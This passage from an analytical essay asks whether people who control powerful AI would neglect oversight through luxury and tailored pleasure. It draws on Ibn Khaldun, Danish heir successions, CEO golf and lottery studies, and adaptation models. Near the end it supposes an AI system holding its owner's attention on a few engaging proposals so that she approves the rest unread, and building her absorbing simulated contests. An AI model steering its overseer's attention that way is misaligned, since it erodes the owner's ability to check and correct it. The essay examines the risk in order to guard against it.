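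Ibn Khaldun set out the theory in the *Muqaddimah* of 1377. Leezenberg (2024), in *Ibn Khaldûn, The Muqaddima, 1377*, describes the work as the introduction to a much longer chronicle, mainly of North African Muslim dynasties. Ibn Khaldun had seen some of these dynasties up close. According to the magazine AramcoWorld (2006), he offered his services to Abu 'Inan, who had displaced his father as ruler of Fez, and left for Granada in 1362 after many changes of fortune, including two years in prison. Governments around him fell unusually often, so he may have mistaken a feature of his region for a general law.

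### How a family wins power and loses it

Ibn Khaldun's theory starts from *asabiyya*, usually translated as group feeling or solidarity. It is the affection that makes people willing to fight and die for each other. It usually comes from kinship, but he thought growing up together or long service could produce it too. He found it strongest among desert tribes, who led hard lives and had to defend themselves. A tribe with strong solidarity absorbs its neighbours until it can challenge the ruling dynasty, and it takes over if that dynasty is weak. A shared religion helps by reducing jealousy within the group.

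Victory then changes how the winners live. Ibn Khaldun repeats a story that the Arabs who captured the Persian king's treasuries mistook his camphor for salt and put it in their dough. By the time the caliph al-Ma'mun married, mules could spend a year delivering firewood that the kitchens burned in one night.

Several things then go wrong at about the same time. The ruler wants the glory for himself, so he shuts out the relatives who fought beside him. Their children come to think of army pay as a salary, and few people are willing to die for a salary. Everyone's expenses rise faster than tax revenue. The ruler raises his soldiers' pay to cover their new tastes, so he can afford fewer soldiers, and after several such raises the army is too small to defend him. Meanwhile, a generation grows up without ever going hungry or crossing a desert.

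The ruler makes up the shortage with clients and hired troops from outside the family. This can work for a while. The Turkish rulers of Egypt kept buying new slave soldiers, who put up with hardship better than the sons of earlier recruits did. But once Arab solidarity had gone, the Abbasid caliphs of Baghdad relied on Persians, Turks and others, who took control of the provinces and eventually of the caliphs themselves.

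Ibn Khaldun saw the same sequence closer to home. The Almoravids, backed by a Berber tribe with strong solidarity, crossed from Africa into Spain and pushed out small princes who no longer had a tribe to support them. The Almohads came later, and some of their rulers eventually hired Arabs and other Berbers because their own people had grown used to luxury.

### Three generations of forty years

Ibn Khaldun wrote that dynasties, as a rule, last no longer than three generations of forty years each. The first generation keeps the toughness of the desert and shares its glory among its members. The second lives in comfort under a single dominant ruler, but its members knew the founders and keep some of their habits. The third has completely forgotten desert life and needs others to defend it.

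He also traced the prestige of a single family over four generations. The builder knows the work it took to gain his position. His son learned from him directly, and his grandson follows tradition. The great-grandson, whom Ibn Khaldun calls "the destroyer", thinks people obey him because of his birth. He doesn't know that his ancestors earned this obedience by treating their followers with respect, so he treats his own with contempt, and they find another leader.

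Ibn Khaldun reached the figure of 120 years by multiplying a forty-year generation by three, not by averaging the lengths of actual dynasties. He chose forty years as the time a person needs to reach maturity, and found support in the Israelites' forty years in the desert, which he thought had allowed a humiliated generation to die out. The total also matched the natural human lifespan according to physicians and astrologers. He allowed for many exceptions. A feeble dynasty may survive because nobody attacks it, and a large one takes longer to fall because it loses its distant provinces one at a time. By his own account, Arab rule lasted more than three centuries. These exceptions make it hard to test his figure against the length of any actual dynasty.

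### The ruler who keeps only the ceremonies

One chapter of the *Muqaddimah* describes a ruler who keeps his throne but loses control of everything else. This usually happens after a child or a weak member of the family inherits, sometimes because the previous ruler's servants chose him. Someone else, perhaps a guardian, a minister or one of his father's clients, has to govern for him. This man gives the impression that he is looking after the heir's power until the heir can use it, but he prevents the heir from ever taking over.

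In Ibn Khaldun's account, the minister first tells the young ruler that meeting his father's old friends would lower people's respect for him and break the rules of etiquette. The minister wants the boy to know nobody else, and to become so used to him that he would never think of replacing him. He also supplies every luxury, so that the boy will "forget to look at government affairs". The boy grows up believing that a ruler's work is to sit on the throne, shake hands, hear people call him Sire and spend time in the harem. He assumes that the army, the treasury and the frontiers are the minister's business. In time the minister passes his position to his own children.

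The minister avoids taking the royal titles, because the ruler's tribe owes its loyalty to the ruling family and would resent it and turn on him. He therefore presents every decision as the ruler's, much as the Merovingian mayors did. Ibn Khaldun's examples include the Buyids, who controlled the caliphs in Baghdad, and al-Mansur, who ruled Muslim Spain in place of a young caliph. Occasionally a secluded ruler realises what has happened and has the minister killed or dismissed. Ibn Khaldun thought this very rare, because someone with that upbringing doesn't want to govern.

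Ibn Khaldun's description nearly fits Tianqi and Wei Zhongxian, who lived two and a half centuries later. But in his chapter the boy loses power because he is a child, and pleasure later keeps him from trying to regain it. Pleasure plays a larger part in the story of the port owner, who was already overseeing her system when the serial drew her away.

The port owner's grandson might inherit the serial, the proposals and the approval button together, and conclude that an owner's job is just to press the button. Unlike her, he would never have formed the habit of checking proposals, so he would have no habit to return to if someone took the serial away.

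### Pleasure, upbringing and support

Ibn Khaldun blames luxury for most of this, but he runs together at least three causes, and they threaten different people.

*Pleasure* can distract anyone, including a founder, and the distraction should end when the pleasure does. Pleasure plays a modest role in Ibn Khaldun's own account, which divides the life of a dynasty into five stages. In the third, the ruler enjoys his wealth and puts up great buildings, but he also keeps his accounts in order, inspects his troops and pays them every month. In the fifth, the ruler spends the soldiers' pay on his amusements and gives important jobs to people who can't do them. Both rulers have pleasures available, so something else must explain why only the later one neglects his work.

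*Upbringing without hardship* affects heirs but not founders. The slave soldiers are Ibn Khaldun's best evidence for it, because new recruits and the sons of old recruits served the same rulers but had very different childhoods. However, a newly bought soldier also had no family or property in the country and depended entirely on his master. The comparison also concerns hunger and privation on campaign, which is very different from reading a forecast carefully. And the schooling of the Qing princes showed that a rich childhood need not be idle.

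*Loss of the group's support* can ruin even a diligent ruler. It begins when he pushes his relatives aside, which may happen in the first generation, before luxury has weakened anyone. An owner of powerful AI has control through the law and her passwords, so she does not need relatives who would die for her. But she needs people who will tell her when the system is wrong and help her take a job back from it. If she replaces those people with the system, she repeats the caliphs' mistake of relying on a force they might one day have to resist.

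Ibn Khaldun didn't think a ruler should watch everything, though. He thought a very clever ruler foresees too much and demands more than his subjects can do, while a mild ruler is usually somewhat careless. His ideal ruler would probably have approved some of the forty proposals without reading them.

### Attempts to measure the cycle

If dynasties age, old ones should be more likely to fall than young ones. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) explains that Marten Scheffer and colleagues looked for this pattern in 324 premodern states over five millennia, using an approach common in the study of human mortality. Their paper, *The vulnerability of aging states*, reports that a state's risk of ending rises over its first 200 years and then levels off, so some states last for millennia.

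Ibn Khaldun would have expected the rise. The levelling off fits poorly with his idea of a fixed lifespan, which requires the risk to keep climbing, as it does in people, whose risk of dying doubles every six or seven years. The study also counts states, not ruling families, and a state can survive a change of ruling family. Scheffer and colleagues leave open what weakens states over those two centuries.

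Peter Turchin has modeled the cycle with equations in which a polity's size and its asabiyya (solidarity) change together over time. *Spiral orbits and oscillations in historical evolution of empires* (Cheon and Poghosyan, 2015) describes his model and extends it with a second resource, "metaasabiya", for the culture that sustains a polity in its later years. Models like these can show that solidarity is capable of driving a rise and fall, but we need evidence to tell whether it drove any particular one.

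Turchin, Grinin and colleagues (2006), in *Scientific prediction in historical sociology*, fitted a model loosely based on Ibn Khaldun to Saudi Arabia. They predicted that the country's debt would become unmanageable in 5 to 20 years and that the state would collapse soon afterwards. They proposed to compare this over two decades with a rival scenario in which the kingdom avoided the crisis through economic and political reform. The two decades ended in 2026, and the Saudi state has not collapsed. The timing depended on oil prices, which partly excuses the failed forecast. Even a correct forecast would have supported only Ibn Khaldun's point about spending outgrowing revenue, because the model concerns debt and does not include rulers neglecting the work of government.

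Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, fitted a single curve to the territory of fourteen empires. Their equation is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = rx\left(1 - e^{\alpha t}\right)$$

where *x* is territory as a share of its maximum, *r* sets the speed of expansion, and *t* is time measured from the peak. Before the peak the bracket is positive and the empire grows. At the peak it is zero, and afterwards it becomes more and more negative. The authors interpret the exponential term as the cost of administration and coordination, which grows at the rate α. For Britain the fitted rate is about 7 per cent a year, and Britain's Colonial Service did grow by 5 to 7 per cent a year between 1900 and 1954.

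But the equation would give exactly the same curve if the burden were luxury rather than administration. The curve also fits Nazi Germany and Napoleonic France, which lost their conquests to foreign armies within a few years. The paper also smooths the data, treating some sudden losses as quirks of record-keeping. One example it gives is Portugal's loss of 90 per cent of its territory between 1820 and 1822, although Brazil did become independent in 1822.

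Ibn Khaldun's claim about religion has some statistical support. Iyigun's *Monotheism (From a Sociopolitical & Economic Perspective)* (2009) found that, among 277 civilisations between 2900 BCE and 1750 CE, those that followed Judaism, Christianity or Islam had better odds of survival, though they may have differed from the rest in many other ways. None of these studies measured how comfortably rulers lived or how much attention they paid to their work.

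### Heirs in Danish firms

Family firms allow a closer comparison, because an heir and an outsider can hold the same job. Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues (2006), in *Inside the Family Firm*, studied 5,334 changes of chief executive in Danish companies between 1994 and 2002. In a third of them, the successor was related to the outgoing chief executive by blood or marriage. Relative to other firms in the same industry, profit as a share of assets rose by 1.3 percentage points under outsiders and barely changed under relatives.

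That comparison could mislead, because families might keep the job when business is good and hire an outsider when it isn't. Bennedsen and colleagues therefore looked for something that made a family successor more likely but had no other effect on the firm, and chose the sex of the departing chief executive's first child. A relative took over in 39 per cent of cases when the first child was a boy and 29.4 per cent when it was a girl. A child's sex is a matter of chance, and before the handover the two groups of firms were alike in size, age and profitability.

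After the handover, profitability in the first-son firms fell by about one percentage point relative to the first-daughter firms. Only about one firm in ten had a family successor because the first child was a boy. If those firms account for the whole difference, the effect on them must be about ten times as large. The main estimates are six percentage points or more, summarised cautiously as at least four. The average firm in the sample earned 6.5 per cent on its assets, so even four points is a large drop. The firms did not recover in the following years.

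The gap was particularly large in fast-growing industries and those with highly skilled workers. In industries where family successions were common, the evidence for a gap was inconclusive. Directing powerful AI is probably more like running a business in the first two kinds of industry, where a family is less likely to include the right person.

Comfort doesn't explain all of this. The typical firm that passed to a relative had about $1.4 million in assets, too little to raise an heir in the luxury a caliph's son enjoyed. Bennedsen and colleagues put more weight on the small number of candidates in any family. Outsiders were more likely to have run a company before and to have gone to college, so even a hard-working heir may be the wrong person for the job. The Danish records cover profits and careers but not how heirs spent their days.

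They also cannot settle whether families lose their wealth in three generations, as the popular saying goes, because they include only one succession per firm. Dividing wealth among heirs would explain some of that decline. The departing Danish chief executives who had children had 2.2 on average. If each generation divides a fortune equally among that many children, each of the founder's grandchildren gets about a fifth of it, even if nobody wastes any. The saying also starts with people who did exceptionally well, some of whom were lucky, and their descendants will usually have more ordinary luck. Evidence that comfort is to blame would have to show a steeper decline than division and luck would produce by themselves.

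### Founders and successors

If Ibn Khaldun's theory holds, the first people to direct powerful AI are less likely to stop overseeing it than their successors are. Someone who ran ports before the AI did has found mistakes in forecasts and seen the harm they caused. Her successors may only ever have seen proposals that turned out well. Like the great-grandson in Ibn Khaldun's theory, who thinks people obey him because of his birth, they could easily assume that the AI serves them because they own it, and never learn how much depended on her rejecting bad proposals.

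This may take much less than 120 years. Ibn Khaldun's forty-year generation is the time it takes for one set of people to die and another to grow up, but organisations replace their staff far faster. A deputy who joins the port company five years after the system took over has never scheduled a ship without it, however hard her childhood was. If oversight depends on practice rather than toughness, the company could reach its third generation within fifteen years.

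Whether the founder herself is at risk depends on which of Ibn Khaldun's causes of decline is at work. A soft upbringing is no threat to her, because she has already grown up. She can lose other people's support as soon as she starts replacing them with AI. Ibn Khaldun trusted early habits to protect the first generation from pleasure, but the pleasures he knew were banquets, gardens and fine clothes, not a serial that changes each night to suit one person.

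The Danish results suggest that she should choose a successor for ability and consider people outside her family. She would probably ask the system for advice on the candidates, as she does on everything else. Ibn Khaldun noticed that when servants had a say in the succession, the throne sometimes went to a child.

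## Why many rich and powerful people keep working

A billion dollars invested at 3 per cent earns about $82,000 a day. Someone with that income can already have private cooks, musicians at dinner, several houses and company at any hour. Yet many billionaires keep running their companies for decades after they could have retired, and many heads of government who could retire comfortably fight for another term. If pleasure and comfort easily drew people away from making decisions, these people should have stopped. They are better evidence against the third step of the argument than Louis XIV, because there are many of them and researchers can measure how they spend their time.

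### What owners and executives do

American tax records show that most rich business owners work in their firms. Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2019), in *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century*, linked 11 million private firms to their owners. In 2014 about 140,000 of these owners had incomes above $1.6 million, which put them in the top 0.1 per cent. Only 7 per cent of the owners in that group reported taking no material part in running any of their firms. (Owners have a tax reason to call themselves active, so the true share may be higher.)

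Smith and colleagues tested how much the firms depended on their owners by looking at what happened when an owner died before old age. They matched the firms of owners who had earned more than $1 million in the year before their death to similar firms whose owners survived. Profits in the two groups moved together until the death, then fell by 82 per cent in the firms that had lost an owner and stayed down. When owners retired, profits fell by 83 per cent. After averaging over several income groups, Smith and colleagues attribute about three-quarters of these firms' profits to the owners rather than to their capital.

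The owners were evidently doing something valuable, but it was not always decision-making. The estimate also covers their reputation and contacts, which a firm loses too when its owner dies. Many of the firms were law practices, doctors' surgeries or car dealerships, and an owner who treated patients contributed that work as well as decisions. Part of the fall in profit comes from accounting, because owners often take their pay as profit, while a hired successor draws a salary that reduces it. Still, the owners had a strong reason to keep working, because most of their income would disappear if they stopped. The port owner may not have this reason, since she loses no income by watching her serial if her system runs the ports equally well without her.

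People who run very large companies also work long hours. Porter and Nohria, in *How CEOs Manage Time*, followed 27 chief executives for three months each. The executives' companies had average revenues of $13.1 billion. Each executive's assistant recorded the executive's activities in 15-minute blocks, day and night. The executives worked an average of 62.5 hours a week, and did some business on 79 per cent of weekend days and 70 per cent of days on holiday. They had about two hours a day for television, reading, hobbies and other downtime.

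All 27 had attended a Harvard workshop for new chief executives, so the study probably observed them when they were most eager to work. Executives who planned to work little during the study might not have volunteered. The participants also had boards that could dismiss them, while the port owner has no board and is not new to the job.

### Golf

At least one study has found leisure crowding out work among chief executives. In *Shirking CEOs*, Biggerstaff, Cicero and Puckett (2014) measured leisure by golf, because it is many executives' favourite pastime and takes a lot of time. Golfers who want an official handicap, a number that rates their skill, must report their scores. According to The Fiscal Times' *The Secret Indicator of a Bad CEO* (2016), the researchers looked up the heads of large American companies in the handicap system, found 363 of them, and counted the rounds they reported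 between 2008 and 2012. The executives averaged 16 rounds a year, the researchers wrote in BusinessDay, but several reported more than 100.

The most frequent golfers, a quarter of the company heads studied, played at least 22 rounds a year. In those years, their companies' return on assets was more than one percentage point lower than that of companies whose heads played less. Their companies' market value relative to assets was also almost 10 per cent lower than that of otherwise similar firms.

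Executives may play more golf when their company is already failing, or when it has so little to do that nobody needs them. To account for this, Biggerstaff and colleagues looked only at the part of each executive's golf that the weather near headquarters could explain. A company's performance doesn't affect the weather, and this weather-driven golf was still associated with lower returns. This is a good check, though sunny places may differ from rainy ones in other ways that affect profits.

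Golf took up surprisingly little time. The quarter of executives who golfed most averaged 37 rounds a year. If a round takes five hours, they golfed about 105 hours a year more than the study's average executive, which is less than two of the working weeks that Porter and Nohria recorded. That alone seems far too little to cost a company a tenth of its value. More likely, heavy golfers also gave the company less attention in ways that nobody recorded, and good weather probably tempts people to do other things besides golf.

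Executives played less golf when they owned more of the company's shares, and more golf the longer they had been in the job. New chief executives who played a lot tended to cut back, perhaps because they feared their boards, while long-serving ones kept playing. The port owner's whole fortune is in her company, which should keep her attentive. But she has held her position for years and nobody can remove her, and in this study executives who felt secure played the most golf. Her shares also give her less incentive than the executives' shares gave them if her company's profits no longer depend on what she does.

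### People who became rich by chance

Founders and chief executives got their money by working, so unsurprisingly they like to work. But lotteries give people money regardless of how ambitious they are. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) studied about 200,000 working-age lottery players in Sweden. People who buy more tickets win more, so the researchers compared only players who had the same chance of each prize.

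Cesarini and colleagues found that Swedish lottery winners immediately began working slightly less, and that the effect lasted at least ten years. For every 100 kronor they won, they earned about 1.1 kronor less each year. A prize of a million kronor, roughly six years of a typical Swede's disposable income, reduced the working week by 1.3 hours and the share of winners in work by about two percentage points. Self-employed winners, who have more freedom over their hours, cut their earnings by about as much as employees did. Winners who got all the money at once behaved much like those who received monthly instalments, so there was no sign of people giving up work for a spending spree.

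American lottery winners cut back about twice as much. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) followed 90,731 people who won at least $30,000 and compared them with people who won later. For every $100 of new wealth, winners earned about $2.30 less a year. Put another way, households earned about 50 cents less from work for each extra dollar a prize gave them to live on in a given year. The drop was 67 cents for households in the top quarter of incomes and 31 cents for those in the bottom quarter, although winners in the bottom quarter were more likely to stop working altogether.

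So unearned money does lead people to work less, but most winners kept their jobs. Most of them didn't win enough to quit. The median American prize was worth about $44,000 after tax, or $1,900 a year over the rest of the winner's life. Winners of more than a million dollars cut their yearly earnings by less than $1 per $100 won, but this doesn't show that they kept working, because, as Golosov and colleagues point out, earnings cannot fall below zero. The average winner had been earning about $34,500 a year. Someone with that wage who won $5 million and never worked again would have cut their earnings by only 69 cents per $100 won.

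### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes expected nearly everybody to work less. Pecchi and Piga write in *Revisiting Keynes* that he imagined people in 2030 would be free from want and work no more than fifteen hours a week. In a passage reproduced on the website For Work / Against Work, he wrote that the "old Adam" in people would still need some work to be contented, and that three hours a day would satisfy it in most of us.

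By the 2010s, developed countries were about as rich as Keynes had expected, but working hours had not fallen as far as he predicted, according to a Project Syndicate commentary from that decade. People in work still averaged about 40 hours a week, and hours had not fallen since the early 1980s. Most people kept working despite a century of improvements in food, heating and entertainment.

The fact that most people still work more than the fifteen hours a week Keynes predicted is weaker evidence about the port owner than it looks. Most people became richer because their wages rose, and people with higher wages lose more pay when they take an hour off. Many employees also can't choose a fifteen-hour week because no employer offers them one. A lottery prize makes people richer without changing how much they lose by taking an hour off. The profits of an AI-run company would similarly reach its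 owner whether or not she worked that day. The lottery winners, who did cut back, are therefore a better guide to what she would do than wage earners are.

### Motives that comfort leaves alone

Even so, people who could stop working tomorrow often don't. They stay for several reasons, only some of which would lead an owner to keep checking her AI's decisions and not just keep her job.

The most obvious reason is rivalry. A billionaire compares herself with other billionaires, who have equally good cooks and houses, so more comfort does not put her ahead of them, but a bigger company might. Rivalry keeps her working only while her rivals are still trying and the result reflects on her. If AI runs everybody's company, beating a rival may feel more like owning the faster racehorse, though people care a great deal about that too.

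Some people enjoy power for its own sake. They like giving orders and seeing them carried out. But they can enjoy giving orders without examining them, and a system that carries out every instruction immediately may be more fun to command than a staff that argues.

A founder who has been "the woman who runs the ports" for thirty years may not know who she would be if she retired. This gives her a strong reason to keep her title but much less reason to read the proposals, since the port owner kept her title without reading anything.

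A person with a mission, such as curing a disease or defending a country, wants a result that comfort can't produce. She has a good reason to review the AI's work carefully, because a bad decision sets the cause back. But once the AI has a better record than she does, the same motive may lead her to leave it alone, since overruling it could delay the result she wants.

Many people also like the work. The executives Porter and Nohria studied had 37 meetings a week and spent 61 per cent of their working time face to face with other people. Much of the enjoyment probably comes from being around others, arguing with them and feeling needed. An AI that ran the firm would make most of those meetings unnecessary and leave the owner with written proposals to review, which few people look forward to.

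Finally, some powerful people keep working out of fear. A politician who relaxes may lose the next election, and a dictator may be killed. Fear is a good motive for oversight because it makes people suspicious of what their subordinates tell them. But it depends on having enemies, and an owner with no rivals would have few, especially if her AI system protected her position well. She might have good reason to fear the system itself, but nothing in her pleasant daily life would remind her of the danger.

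### Whether ambition would protect the people who direct AI

The example of the working rich leaves out everyone who chose comfort over work. Suppose 1,000 people each make $10 million, and 900 of them retire to enjoy it. Only the remaining 100 have much chance of becoming billionaires. A survey of billionaires would then find that almost all of them prefer working to a life of leisure, even though 90% of the people who could afford to retire had done so. These numbers are invented, but some selection like this must happen, because few people reach the top of a company or a government without wanting it more than a quiet life.

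People who inherit control of powerful AI, or sit on a controlling committee by appointment or rotation, need not have much drive. Existing records show little about how hard heirs work. Smith and colleagues could trace the parents of top earners aged 32 to 34, and more than three-quarters had parents outside the top 1 per cent. Some of the rest, who had rich parents, may have drawn a salary from the family firm without doing much work. Lottery winners may be the closest thing to a random sample of heirs, and they worked somewhat less after winning.

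However, selection is also reassuring, because the first people to direct powerful AI will probably be founders and political leaders who have spent decades turning down chances to relax. Committee seats also tend to go to people who fought for them. The most driven principals would then be in charge during the early years, which may matter most because that is when people decide how much authority to give these systems. This is a good reason to expect the first principals to keep working. It is less clear that they would stay as careful after they had won, since few of them have ever held a position that no rival could threaten.

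Today's luxuries are also a weak test because most of them aren't designed for one person. A yacht is much the same whoever buys it. The port owner's serial can learn that its viewer is bored by sunsets and likes to win arguments, and it changes the next episode accordingly. A billionaire who has kept working despite the appeal of yachts has not yet resisted anything like that serial.

Rich people have never had to rely on ready-made pleasures. Rulers had courts that studied their tastes, and arranging the emperor Tianqi's amusements was part of Wei Zhongxian's job. Louis XIV had a court like that and still went to his council. Rich people can also buy drugs that act on the brain more directly than any story could, and most of them evidently don't ruin themselves. This makes it less likely that better tailoring alone would absorb a driven person. AI might still manage it, because courtiers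 had to sleep, could try only a few ideas a day, and never had a record of everything that held their master's attention.

The working rich might also be a poor example because they can be at work without really judging anything. Porter and Nohria's executives spent 72 per cent of their working time in meetings and 28 per cent alone. Only 18 per cent of the time alone came in blocks of two hours or more, which in a 62.5-hour week leaves about three hours for long, uninterrupted thought. Porter and Nohria say that a chief executive cannot make "or even ratify" most decisions directly, and they warn of a real risk that executives operate in a bubble.

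The executives do much of their checking in meetings. They spent a quarter of their time on reviews of the business, and nearly half of their time inside the company with the managers who reported to them. Someone who has known a finance director for ten years can learn a lot from how he answers an awkward question. Delegation of this kind can work well with very little reading, because the people in the room know different things and some of them would like to see a colleague's plan fail. An owner who replaced those managers with a single AI system could still work sixty hours a week, but everything she heard would come from the system she was supposed to be checking.

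The pleasures discussed so far, such as dinners, serials and sunsets, are passive, and ambitious people may well find them dull. An AI could offer them something closer to what they want. Suppose the port owner gives up her serial after a week. The system then builds her a simulated shipping empire, with rivals good enough to beat her one time in three, a deputy who is usually loyal but sometimes betrays her, and newspapers that report her victories. She works hard at it for sixty hours a week. This superstimulus triggers her drive, so the qualities that took her to the top would make her more likely to be captured by it than a lazier person would be.

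The natural reply is that ambitious people want real achievements. Someone who conquered simulated ports would know she had conquered nothing, and her real rivals would laugh at her. Someone with a mission, such as curing a disease, would have even less use for a simulation, because it would cure nobody. The desire for real achievement is probably the best defence driven people have against becoming absorbed in AI-made pleasure, and it may be enough for many of them.

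The golf study gives some reason for doubt. The executives in the study had real companies to run and had beaten many competitors for the chance to run them, yet some recorded more than 100 rounds of golf in a year. They did this without being deceived, since everyone who has a golf handicap knows it is an artificial achievement with no use outside golf. The game had a clear score and steady progress, and the other players were real, so success could impress people they knew. An AI could likewise set up a contest among the owners of several AI-run companies, who would then win status from the very people whose opinion they cared about.

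The system might keep the owner occupied without a separate game, by making three of the forty real proposals it sends her each day absorbing. Those three would be hard but solvable, with an opponent to outwit and a result she could see by evening. She would read them closely, sometimes reject one, and feel that she had run her company. She would approve the other 37 at a glance, and the most important proposal might be among them. This could happen without any plan to mislead her, if the system had merely learned which proposals held her attention. She could guard against it by having someone else, or a random draw, choose which proposals she reads closely.

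## Whether pleasure keeps its hold

A serial that delights the port owner in its first week may bore her by its third month. If AI-made pleasures wear off like that, the second step of the argument fails, and she regains her attention whether or not she uses it to review proposals. Pleasures lose their appeal in at least three ways, and a system would have to overcome all of them to keep someone entertained for years.

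*Hedonic adaptation* takes weeks or years. A new house thrills its owner at first, but a year later she hardly notices it. *Satiation* sets in within a single sitting and then wears off. Someone who has finished a large dinner doesn't want a second one, but she will be hungry again tomorrow, and most people still enjoy dinner after eating thousands of them. *Boredom* is a restless feeling that one's attention could be put to better use. It can begin ten minutes into a lecture on an unfamiliar subject, so it requires neither long familiarity nor excess.

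### How fast the serial would have to improve

A simple model shows how adaptation works. Let *c* be the strength of the current stimulus and *h* the strength a person is used to. The pleasure she feels, *d*, is the difference between them:

$$d = c - h$$

After each period she gets used to part of the change. If *h* closes a fraction *a* of the gap, then

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + a\,(c_t - h_t)$$

Suppose a period is a month, *a* is 0.5, and the serial raises *c* by 10 and then stays as good. The owner feels a pleasure of 10 in the first month, then 5, 2.5 and 1.25 in the next three. If the serial instead improves by *g* every month, adaptation takes away *a* × *d* each month and the improvement adds *g*, so felt pleasure holds steady when the two are equal, at *d* = *g*/*a*. With *a* at 0.5, an improvement of 5 a month keeps her pleasure at 10.

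| Month | Unchanging serial: *c* | *h* | *d* | Improving serial: *c* | *h* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 8.75 | 1.25 | 25 | 15 | 10 |

After ten years, the serial would need a strength of 605, about sixty times the strength that delighted her at the start. If it ever stopped improving, her pleasure would halve every month.

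But the system might not have to make anything stronger if people adapt to each kind of pleasure separately. Suppose it has seven kinds of entertainment, each with a strength of 10, and gives the owner one a day. She gets halfway used to each kind on the day she has it, and loses half of that familiarity on every day she doesn't. Each kind then still gives her about 9.9 of pleasure every time, provided she doesn't long for the other six. Tianqi's eunuchs offered him a similar variety.

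The model also explains why a faded pleasure can be hard to give up. By the fourth month of the unchanging serial, the owner is used to a strength of 8.75 and feels a pleasure of only 1.25. If somebody takes the serial away, *c* drops to zero and she feels −8.75.

Something similar can happen within a day. If she alternates between the serial, at 10, and her proposals, at 0, she settles into feeling about 6.7 during the serial and −6.7 during the proposals, which felt neutral before the serial existed. In this model the highs and lows cancel out unless the stimulus keeps growing, so she is no happier overall, but all her lows now come while she is overseeing the AI.

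### Lottery winners

The classic evidence for adaptation comes from people who suddenly became rich. *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), by Philip Brickman and colleagues, predicted that a big win would not make people much happier, because winners would get used to the new pleasures their money bought and ordinary pleasures would seem feeble after the thrill of winning. The study compared 22 winners of large prizes with 22 people who had not won. The winners were no happier, and they took significantly less pleasure in a series of everyday events.

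With only 22 people in each group, the study would more often than not have missed a fairly substantial gain in happiness of half a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). The winners may also have differed from the comparison group before they won.

A much larger Swedish study found that part of the gain lasts. The Swedish Institute for Social Research's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life* summarises work by Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini, who surveyed 3,334 lottery players in 2016. Just over 400 had won at least 1.5 million kronor. More than a decade after winning, they were still more satisfied with their lives than small winners and non-winners. They rated themselves slightly happier too, but that difference could be due to chance. Lindqvist suspects that people answer the happiness question based on how they feel at the moment,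 and the satisfaction question based on whether they have what they think they can demand of life.

Momentary pleasure would draw the port owner away from her proposals, and the Swedish results leave open whether money has a lasting effect on such pleasure. Lasting satisfaction could also weaken oversight, because an owner who is thoroughly content with her arrangements has little reason to look into them, even if nothing in her day is especially enjoyable. Most of the Swedish winners also still had a good part of their money after ten years, so it continued to be useful to them.

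### Satiation and computer games

In *Building a neuroscience of pleasure and well-being*, the neuroscientists Berridge and Kringelbach describe everyday pleasure as a cycle in which a person wants something, enjoys it, and then has had enough for a while. They suggest that this last phase may be brief or absent for a few rewards. Their candidates are money, some abstract rewards, and some drugs and forms of brain stimulation that act fairly directly on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. They don't list stories, but progress in a game is arguably an abstract reward.

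Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2020), in *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, estimated how slowly people tire of computer games. In their model, the value of one more hour of an activity, for someone who already spends *t* hours on it, is proportional to

$$t^{-1/\eta}$$

where η is larger for activities that people tire of slowly. If η is 1, doubling the hours halves the value of the next one. If η is 4, doubling the hours lowers it by only 16 per cent.

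In the model, people spend more time on an activity when it gets better only if η is above 1. If η is below 1, they get what they wanted from it sooner and do something else. An excellent serial could therefore take up less of the port owner's time than a mediocre one.

Aguiar and colleagues used American time diaries to see which activities people tire of slowly. They looked at what people did when they had more free time for reasons outside their control, such as the Great Recession's uneven effects across states and industries. Among men aged 21 to 30, 1 per cent more leisure went with about 2.5 per cent more gaming and other recreational computer use. The increase for other groups was about one percentage point smaller.

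Between 2004–07 and 2014–17, young men's recreational computer time rose by 60 per cent, or 2.7 hours a week. Their total leisure time also grew, which would explain a rise of 22 per cent, and Aguiar and colleagues attribute the rest to better games and computers. They estimate that this improvement reduced young men's working hours by 2.2 per cent, nearly half of the decline over the period. They found no such effect among older men and a much smaller one among women.

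Better entertainment probably crowded out some of young men's work, but only about 50 minutes a week. They also spent less time on other leisure, which fits the view in *Dream machine* that new entertainment mostly replaces old. One weakness of the estimate is that the model would treat a change in young men's tastes as an improvement in games. The diaries also can't show whether gaming is habit-forming. Most of these men needed their wages, which must have limited how far they could cut their hours. If the pattern holds for people who don't need wages, games are less of a risk to a middle-aged port owner than to the son who will inherit her company.

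### Boredom

Boredom prompts a person to look for something better to do, so it depends on the alternatives as well as the activity. A prisoner may read a dull novel with great interest but, once free, put a similar one down after two pages. The port owner's serial will bore her if its plots start to repeat, but the system can bring in a new plot as soon as her attention drifts.

Even if the serial bores her, she will go back to her proposals only if they look like a better use of her time than anything else. They probably won't, because most of today's forty resemble yesterday's and the system has a good record. People who are bored with one programme usually switch to another. Boredom may even drive her away from the proposals more than from the serial, because they now seem duller by comparison, though they haven't changed. An owner who likes the business, or likes arguing with the people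 in it, is more likely to go back, because just watching will bore her sooner.

### Wanting without liking

An owner who no longer enjoys her serial may keep watching it. In *Liking, wanting, and the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction* (2016), Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish *liking*, the pleasure a reward gives, from *wanting*, the pull to seek it out. They attribute wanting to large, robust brain systems that use dopamine, and liking to smaller, more fragile systems that do not depend on dopamine. In their theory, drug addiction is essentially excessive wanting, and the drug need not be especially pleasant.

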